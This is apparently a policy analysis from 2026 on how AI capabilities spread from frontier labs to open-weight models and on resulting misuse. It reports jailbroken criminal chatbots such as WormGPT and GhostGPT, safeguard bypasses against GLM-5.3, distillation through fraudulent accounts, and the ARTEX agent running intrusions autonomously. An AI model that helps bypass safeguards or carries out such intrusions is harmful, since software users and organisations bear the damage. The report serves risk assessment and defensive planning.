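People can use GLM-5.3 without owning a server. CloudPrice's *GLM-5.3* lists several companies that run it for customers, most of them charging $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. A job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost about $18. Twelve RTX 5090 cards would cost around $30,000 at their 2025 price, enough to pay for more than 1,600 such jobs.

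Using a model of a given quality also keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cost of turning a published Firefox security fix into a working exploit with GLM-5.3 at roughly $1,000. If exploit writing follows the same trend, that cost would fall to between $100 and $200 within a year.

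The size of GLM-5.3, which doesn't fit on a gaming card, therefore makes little difference to users whose requests a hosting company will accept, such as a security team checking its own software or an attacker whose requests look like ordinary programming. It still matters to anyone whose requests a host would refuse or report.

Much of the abuse that depends most on privacy, such as making sexual images or cloning a relative's voice, needs only models that already run on home computers, while the strongest open models for writing exploits still run mainly in data centers.

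## How methods and weights reach other developers

Followers catch up sooner than falling costs alone would allow because they copy part of the leader's work. They can read its papers, hire its staff, train their own models on its products' answers, or start from published or leaked weights. Even without these, they can learn from a public product what is possible.

### Published papers and code

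Other developers can learn a method from a paper and avoid many failed experiments, but they still need data, computing power and the skill to make the method work. Google published its 2018 voice-cloning method without code, and one master's student rebuilt the system in about a year. For GPT-3, Rethink Priorities guessed that OpenAI's papers saved other developers about six months.

Leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, design, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety. Open models still matched GPT-4 in 14 to 16 months, about half as long as they had taken to match GPT-3 after its release in 2020. Secrecy may still have caused some delay, because many more companies were trying to catch up by then, which would have shortened the lag.

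Secrecy also stops protecting a method once one follower works it out and publishes it. OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1, but DeepSeek released R1 with a paper on training such a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the overall training pipeline of a later model from Z.ai. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that Chinese companies deliberately build on one another's ideas, so a good method spreads among them quickly.

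### Rediscovery and staff movement

Once a company has shown that something can be done, others can invest in it with less fear of failure. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information. OpenFold, an open reproduction that fully matched it, arrived only after two years.

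Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently have to work out a great deal for themselves. Leading developers can also copy their followers' ideas, especially published ones.

People who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed. Two researchers from Meta's LLaMA team and one from DeepMind founded Mistral in April 2023. The company released its first model that September, and by December its Mixtral model matched GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. The founders also raised a lot of money and could use Meta's LLaMA paper, so their experience explains only part of that speed.

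Some knowledge spreads through conversation, without anyone changing jobs. According to Lambert, it is accepted in Silicon Valley that researchers discuss their companies' latest technical secrets with friends after work. Nobody has measured how many months these conversations save other developers.

Staff movement probably explains less of China's progress. According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

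### Open weights and the LLaMA leak

A developer that starts from another company's weights can spend its whole budget on improving the model. Published and leaked weights are about equally useful for this, though a company may avoid leaked ones for legal reasons.

The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA weights, which the company had offered only to researchers it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use.

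| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA |
| 3 March | Somebody posts a link to the weights on the forum 4chan |
| 10 March | A programmer publishes llama.cpp, which runs LLaMA on a laptop |
| 13 March | Stanford researchers announce Alpaca |
| 30 March | University researchers announce Vicuna, which they fine-tuned on about 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for around $300 |
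| 18 July | Meta lets anyone download Llama 2 and permits most commercial use |

Meta sent takedown notices for the leaked LLaMA weights but could not recall the copies. Some later projects didn't need the leak, because university teams could get LLaMA from Meta. The leak mattered more to the public. Vicuna's developers, for instance, published only the difference between their weights and Meta's, so people needed a copy of LLaMA to use the model.

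Comparable open models arrived between May and July, so the leak brought wide access forward by roughly two to five months. It may also have influenced what companies did next, because they saw from the burst of hobbyist work how much free development an open model could attract.

Other leaks were also quick. In October 2022, intruders stole the code and weights of NovelAI's image generator within days of its launch, and hobbyists built many later models on it. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked after their developers had given the weights to outsiders. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids leaks by outside recipients, but the weights can still be stolen.

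### The distillation accusations of 2026

The US accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 concern distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs, rather than theft of weights. Distillation is legal in itself, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

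A few thousand good answers from one model can help train another, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reporting on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. The review found that distillation had since spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry.

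In February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around access restrictions on OpenAI's models to collect their outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

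Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The periods differ, so daily averages calculated from those figures are easier to compare than the totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
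| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Outsiders can't check these counts, and attribution is difficult. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory was behind nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Either Alibaba's traffic rose steeply in July, or Anthropic later attributed many more exchanges to it.

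On 8 September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their advisory, they called the practice "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. They also objected that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

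None of the six companies commented in response to The Next Web's reports of the advisory. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and the commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. In talks with US officials in July, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters.

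### How much of the gap distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The counts of exchanges can't settle this because they measure how much material a developer collected, not how much its model improved.

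Epoch AI attempts a better measurement of the effect. Distilling R1 into smaller models takes about four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make training ten times as efficient. If distillation cuts a follower's training cost to a third, as the previous section assumed, it saves the follower three to five months. Ending all distillation would then lengthen today's lag of four to seven months to between seven and 12 months.

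Distillation may be losing importance as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. Lambert thought in February that constant distillation probably explained much of open models' ability to keep up, but that learning from experience was making it less relevant. Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which are simulated workplaces or computer systems where a model practises tasks and a program checks the results. Copying another model's answers doesn't provide these environments. But according to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), leading US companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

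A rival's model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that some of the accused developers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers. The two explanations therefore overlap, and Lambert probably understates what a developer can gain from a stronger model.

### GLM-5.3, two months after GLM-5.2

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after publishing the weights of GLM-5.2. It could move this quickly because it kept the same base model, which comes from the long, expensive first stage of training on a large body of text. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, meaning all the training after that stage. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of difficult computer tasks, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%.

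Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with more environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend such a large gain in building exploits. According to the model page, hacking ability also grew faster than Z.ai expected. A developer can therefore cross a dangerous threshold while training a related skill, within weeks of its previous release.

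This account doesn't rule out distillation, because training on another model's outputs is a kind of post-training. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Z.ai happened around the start of those two months. If they were as long as MiniMax's appear to have been, they contained about 26 billion tokens, over six times as many as were required to distill R1. The US advisory also accuses Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

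Distillation is still unlikely to explain all of the gain in exploit writing. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 was clearly better at this than Opus 4.8, and a model that only imitates its teacher seldom surpasses it, though GPT-5.5 may have been a stronger teacher. In his post *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert mainly credits Z.ai's skill and speed of release. He thinks Z.ai publishes a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs for months. That difference shortens the measured lag even without copying.

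Other developers can take the same shortcut by starting from Z.ai's published weights. They need good training environments and considerable computing power, but they don't need to train a base model. Further training can strengthen a particular skill, so tests of an open-weight model at release may soon understate what models built from it can do.

### Why companies give away costly models

Free weights attract users whom a smaller company would otherwise struggle to reach. Customers can run the model on their own machines, which matters to those who don't want to send data to a Chinese company. Z.ai reportedly reached $1 billion in annual revenue, helped by a strong business installing models on customers' computers, according to Lambert's *GLM-5.3*. Good public scores also help its share price and help it attract investors.

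Open release can hurt rivals as well. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that good, cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the leading companies' profit margins. A company that earns its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising, has less to lose. When Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, he also expected outside developers to improve Meta's models for free.

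National policy adds to these motives. AsiaOne reports that China's government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, although its documents contain no instruction for companies to copy American models. Lambert expects other countries to start from open models when they want AI that doesn't depend on a foreign supplier. China's open models could also appeal to foreign companies that find American ones too expensive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

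A competitor's release can also lead a company to open its own models. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. But companies that release open models can pull back when the business case weakens. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, though it said it planned to release open versions of its new models eventually, and Alibaba has moved towards closed releases. Z.ai still publishes its weights, but it let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it.

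Rising training costs could push more developers to stop publishing their models. Success could too, since a company with many paying customers loses more when they can download its product. Government limits on publishing dangerous models would have a more direct effect. If one company stops, little changes while others of similar ability continue to publish. The lag would grow substantially only if the few companies near the frontier stopped at about the same time, and Lambert notes that competition among open developers is fierce.

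### Which routes anyone can close

The savings in this table are rough judgements from the cases above, and they overlap.

| Route | What it transfers | Likely saving | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | A working method | About six months for GPT-3 | All developers near the frontier together |
| Rediscovery | Proof that a goal is reachable | Months | Nobody, once the product is public |
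| Staff movement | Practical know-how | Unmeasured | Nobody, though pay and contracts can slow it |
| Open release | The finished model | The whole training effort | All developers near the frontier, or their governments |
| Leaks and theft | The finished model | Two to five months for LLaMA | Mostly the developer itself |
| Distillation | Examples, tasks and grading | Perhaps three to five months | Developers together, and only in part |

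A developer acting alone has the most control over its own weights. It can refuse to share copies and spend more on security, and no competitor can undo that decision. It can also stop publishing its methods, but this achieves much less if a competitor soon publishes similar ones.

Preventing distillation requires cooperation among AI companies because a developer shut out of one model can turn to another of similar quality. Even joint action would leave gaps. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to prevent. A company could withhold its best model from the public, but it would lose the income and the defensive uses that come with selling it.

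Open release matters most for misuse. Papers, departing staff and distillation help another company build a capability, but that company can still keep it behind an API with safeguards. The capability becomes available to everyone only when somebody publishes or leaks the weights. Measures against copying can reduce the number of developers able to publish and delay the first of them by some months, but the length of the lag ultimately depends on whether and when the least restrictive capable developer chooses to release its weights.

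## From a downloadable model to widespread misuse

Most people can't or won't set up a model themselves, so even after the weights are public, widespread misuse usually requires five more things. Somebody has to wrap the model in a simple interface and find computers to run it on. Sellers need a way to take payment, and users need a community where they can share settings that work. The misuse must also reward the abuser, for example with money, sexual gratification or stolen secrets. How long this takes depends mostly on how much of the job the model does.

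### Why sexual images and voice fraud spread quickly

With a sexual deepfake, the model's output is the harm. A user who gets a poor picture can make another within seconds, at little risk and without an accomplice. The other steps toward widespread misuse also came early. FakeApp provided an interface two months after the first Reddit videos, services were selling finished videos for a few dollars by 2019, and a copy of DeepNude later ran inside a messaging app. People also fine-tuned image models on celebrities and shared the models, which others downloaded almost 15 million times.

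This abuse takes little skill. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), a study of criminal forums, left out threads about sexual images partly because they came mainly from low-level hacking forums.

Besides a voice, telephone fraud requires a victim's number, a believable story and an account to receive the money. Fraudsters had all of these long before voice cloning, so a synthetic voice only has to replace the person making the call. In May 2025, a seller on the forum Exploit.in advertised an automated caller that worked in several languages, asked victims for one-time passcodes and could transfer the call to a human call centre. Another developer planned to give away a similar caller, but was still looking for ways to make it answer faster on a server with 64 virtual processors.

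Such adverts don't show that anyone lost money. Dupont and colleagues also cite early evidence from the cryptocurrency-analysis firm Chainalysis that AI makes online scams considerably larger and more profitable, but they want more data before concluding that cybercrime as a whole has changed.

### What criminals said about AI in 2025

Dupont and colleagues conducted their study with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums and marketplaces. A search for discussions of malicious AI use between January and July 2025 returned 12,707 threads. The researchers kept 163 of them, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, including some that vet their members. Flare's AI tools found, translated and summarised the threads, and the researchers coded them by hand.

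The most common theme, at 24.4% of coded topics, was the misuse of ordinary commercial AI, and about half of those topics concerned ways around safeguards. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legal tools, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. Members liked open models because they refuse fewer requests and run privately, but some thought any model a person could run at home was far too weak for serious work.

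People on the forums also supplied several of the missing steps. One seller offered accounts with Google's $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Another person offered $120 an hour for help setting up models that would answer questions about illegal activity, and two people said they would do it. In March 2025, Exploit.in opened an AI section after members asked for one.

Doubts and worries made up 17.6% of the topics. Experienced members complained that AI wrote faulty code and that good malware still took an expert. The new uses they proposed were more promising for fraud than for writing malware. Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity" stage in the first half of 2025, and that only a small core of innovators had real expertise.

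Forum talk is an imperfect guide to what criminals do. Police and security analysts post under false identities, and anyone with a valuable method has good reason to keep it secret. The data also end almost a year before GLM-5.2, so they come from a time when open models were much worse at long tasks.

### WormGPT and its imitators

The threads mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. WormGPT, which went on sale in 2023, led with 13 mentions. Its seller advertised it as built on an open model, but one forum member remembered it as a service that passed customers' questions to ChatGPT with a prompt to get around the safeguards. The same member said that after the news site KrebsOnSecurity identified WormGPT's author, the author left the forum where the product had started. By May 2025 this member was warning others that WormGPT, FraudGPT and MalGPT were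 scams.

Other products had similar problems. A member described GhostGPT as a Telegram bot running a jailbroken ChatGPT, meaning one tricked into ignoring its safeguards. Buyers also worried that a criminal tool might contain a back door that sent their stolen data to its maker.

Most of these chatbots seem to have repackaged existing models without adding new capabilities, and good open models undercut that business. Roye Bass, a ransomware analyst at the security firm Halcyon, told Axios in June 2026 that attackers could now use GLM-5.2 to build their own versions instead of buying criminal chatbots, jailbreak prompts or stolen access keys. Some repackaged models are also now sold openly. Lambert's *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), a podcast with Florian Brand, links to two companies that sell API access to open models with their refusals removed.

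### Why a model's advice may not be enough

People can fail to complete a task even with a capable model that has no safeguards. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model a genetic engineering workflow. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group that used only the internet or a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

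Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

The trial can't rule out a useful benefit, because so few people finished. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025. The trial does show that good advice didn't make most novices competent at physical work within eight weeks. That result is a poor guide to hacking, because an AI agent can carry out much of a computer intrusion itself.

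### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Soon after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privacy matters to attackers as much as a model's ability. Attackers could already use fake accounts and misleading prompts to get into closed models. But the provider logged what they did, so if it later caught them, the logs would reveal their methods and targets. With GLM-5.2, an attacker could run a capable agent on eight data-center chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe expected a black market in hosted open models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords.

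The forum study supports his point about the value of privacy. Members agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and they advised each other to disguise their questions. But skill was still a constraint. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2, but that many of the AI-written exploits and malware found in real attacks weren't very good.

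GLM-5.3, released in August, was much better at writing exploits, and its safeguards were weak. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques bypassed those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they also expected defenders to benefit.

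On 6 October, Nathan Lambert took the opposite view. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change. In his view, people who warned about open models had made a falsifiable prediction that the current models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on an unprecedented scale.

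A run of critical software flaws, which people online named "Black October", followed later that month. Two of them, known together as PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Another affected GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reports that the GitLab flaw could let an attacker without an account run code on servers that customers manage themselves.

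According to Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, PHP2Shell is weak evidence against open models because two security teams found it using closed models from OpenAI and Google. A 2024 audit had already found one of the two flaws behind PHP2Shell, but PHP's maintainers set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. Attackers were using PHP2Shell before the patch came out on 21 October. The PHP Foundation blamed one company for leaking a video of the exploit and another for publishing fixes six hours early.

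On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he described as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still stressed that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only on people who visit a malicious website.

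Lambert and Saxe would look for different evidence. For Lambert, the important distinction is between technology companies working extra hard on security and public infrastructure actually going down. Saxe names no test, but if he is right, criminals will move from monitored services to private models, and a hosting market will serve them. Both could be right, but private use makes Lambert's evidence harder to interpret because it leaves no records with a provider. Investigators may find a break-in without learning which model helped, so a lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 doesn't show that nobody used it for one.

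### The attacks of autumn 2026

The clearest reported use of a downloadable model in a large campaign involved DeepSeek, not GLM-5.3. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source program that guides a model through a break-in, from surveying the target to stealing data, with little human input.

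*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool to compromise 140 sensitive targets* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. ARTEX could issue over 1,500 commands an hour, whereas human intruders typically managed no more than 40. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets were confirmed or probable victims. Far fewer break-ins are well documented. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful intrusion at nine organisations.

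Microsoft linked ARTEX to a separate group, Storm-0940, which used it to reach the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Most of its targeting failed (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*), but in several cases the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours.

ARTEX probably mattered more to these campaigns than any advance in the model it used. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. CrowdStrike expected obstacles to limit immediate widespread use of PHP2Shell, the flaw that caused most of the alarm. Free software that automates familiar methods can evidently be more useful to an attacker than an alarming new exploit.

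The Vapor Panda campaign only partly supports Saxe's argument. The group had been active since 2021, so it already had the skills that novices lack. Kapko doesn't say whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or used the company's service, which could have logged the attacks.

CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with one day of the month left. The count isn't limited to open models, and some of the rise may come from closer attention. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is also poor evidence of a new kind of harm because, as Lambert points out, the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

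Lambert had taken early reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. But by mid-November, some organisations that asked for emergency help after a breach were being turned away, according to an NBC News report cited in EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026).

So far, this looks more like the acceleration Lambert predicted than a collapse, but he relied too heavily on one quiet month. People needed time to build tools around the models, and the ARTEX campaigns show how quickly attacks can grow once those tools exist.

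### The bottlenecks that remain

| Misuse | What a free model supplies | What the abuser still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of a real person | The finished image | A few photographs, and a place to share the result if the abuser wants an audience |
| Phone and message fraud | The voice, the text and some of the conversation | Victims' contact details, a believable story and accounts to receive the money |
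| Breaking into networks | Code and, with software such as ARTEX, much of the work | Suitable hosting, a way past defences, and the skill to set up the system and use what it steals |
| Biological weapons | Instructions and answers to questions | Materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill |

Almost nothing now slows a determined abuser who wants to make sexual images, though the sites that host and spread the models and images still affect how many people take part. In fraud, receiving and moving the money is probably now harder than producing a convincing voice. Laboratory work still has to be done by hand and takes practice, even for someone who has downloaded a better model.

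Network intrusion is likely to change fastest. Its main bottlenecks have been skill and labour, and attackers can copy a program like ARTEX as freely as they can copy a model. They can also replace the model inside it whenever a better one comes out.

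## What a staged release gains

A developer that can't keep a capability from spreading can still decide who gets it first. In a staged release, some users get a model early so they can prepare, and everyone else gets it later. OpenAI made the best-known early attempt in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments.

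### The four releases of GPT-2

| Date in 2019 | Version OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model on 22 August, six months after the announcement and before OpenAI had released it. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, thought OpenAI's delay was too long, since researchers who find a software flaw often hold back the details for only about a month.

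OpenAI and its partners used the time between GPT-2 releases to study misuse. Readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). Extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also learned that several other organisations could already train such a model, and that some would discuss their publication plans.

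By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, but a more likely reason is that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to propagandists. The last two and a half months of the delay gained very little, since anyone could already download the students' version.

### A period for adaptation

Toner thinks critics of restriction are right but leave the underlying problem unsolved. Governments and developers can lengthen her adaptation buffer, the time people have to prepare. Short delays to open releases make it end later, and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do make it start earlier. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, encouraging companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

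She doesn't promise that this will be enough. One of her worries is that somebody will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to this when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a capability's development, its diffusion, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. A staged release acts on diffusion, while such preparation, which the paper calls adaptation, acts on the last three steps, on the assumption that the capability will spread.

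Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding employees' contact details. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a theft, for instance by keeping some false documents on its servers. A staged release provides none of these protections itself, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

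The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related case for resilience, which distributes defences across society. It calls efforts to stop the spread of AI brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. This is a good objection to relying on restriction permanently, but a much weaker objection to delaying a release by a few months.

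### When disclosure helps defenders more

Defenders need information to prepare, and attackers can use the same information. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe later applied this idea to a single piece of knowledge, asking whether publishing it would help attackers or defenders more.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps those skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to spread.

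Software flaws do well by this standard because programmers can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Physical locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key, and building owners couldn't fix that with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security.

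They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say a researcher should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to make. That is reasonable advice for setting a norm, but one developer can't use it to predict what its own delay will achieve, because competitors may not follow the norm.

For a single developer, a more practical test is how much protective work defenders finish before an open equivalent arrives.

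### A worked example with a five-month lag

Suppose security teams get a new model 150 days before an open equivalent appears, which is about how long open models take to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. A flaw stops being useful to attackers only after four stages.

| Stage | Days needed | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: the model scans the code | 30 | 30 |
| Reporting: people check the result and tell the maintainers | 15 | 45 |
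| Fixing: the maintainers write and release a patch | 15 | 60 |
| Installing: users update their copies | 45 | 105 |

The times for finding and reporting flaws are assumptions. The time for fixing them is close to two weeks, the average for serious flaws according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the early-access programme for Mythos Preview. The 45 days for installing patches is the usual wait between releasing a patch and publishing the flaw's details.

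The first repairs are fully in place on day 105, which leaves 45 days. If the maintainers can release *c* fixes a day, the head start lasts *L* days and one flaw takes *T* days from start to finish, then

flaws closed in time = *c* × (*L* − *T*)

as long as the model has found at least that many. With five fixes a day, the result is 5 × (150 − 105) = 225. If the model finds 1,000 flaws, 775 are still open somewhere when attackers get an equally good model. Finding another thousand wouldn't change the 225.

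Extending the head start by a month would raise the total to 375 flaws closed. Cutting installation time from 45 days to 15 would do the same without withholding anything from anyone. Doubling the number of fixes a day would raise the total to 450. A website's owner can apply fixes immediately, and so could also close 450 flaws at the original pace.

Slow installation can use up the whole head start. Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. If installation alone took that long, the first repairs would be in place on day 150, just as the open model arrived.

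The calculation counts all flaws as equally serious, and attackers still have to find the ones that remain. But it shows why a five-month lag gives defenders much less than five months of useful work.

### How many flaws Project Glasswing fixed

Within about a month of the launch in April 2026, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Anthropic has not published how many of these the partners fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

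Some partners evidently fixed many flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. A release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

The public figures cover open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. As of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The later figures below come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), which counts flaws of every severity.

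| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| The model flags a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| Anthropic or a firm reports it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 |

Between late May and early November, maintainers received about 21 reports and released about three fixes a day. At that pace, they had fixed roughly 400 flaws by late August, when GLM-5.3, an open model with similar skill at building exploits, became available to everyone.

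*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every fix the company knows maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, so it is the better measure of work done, though neither figure shows how many fixes have been installed.

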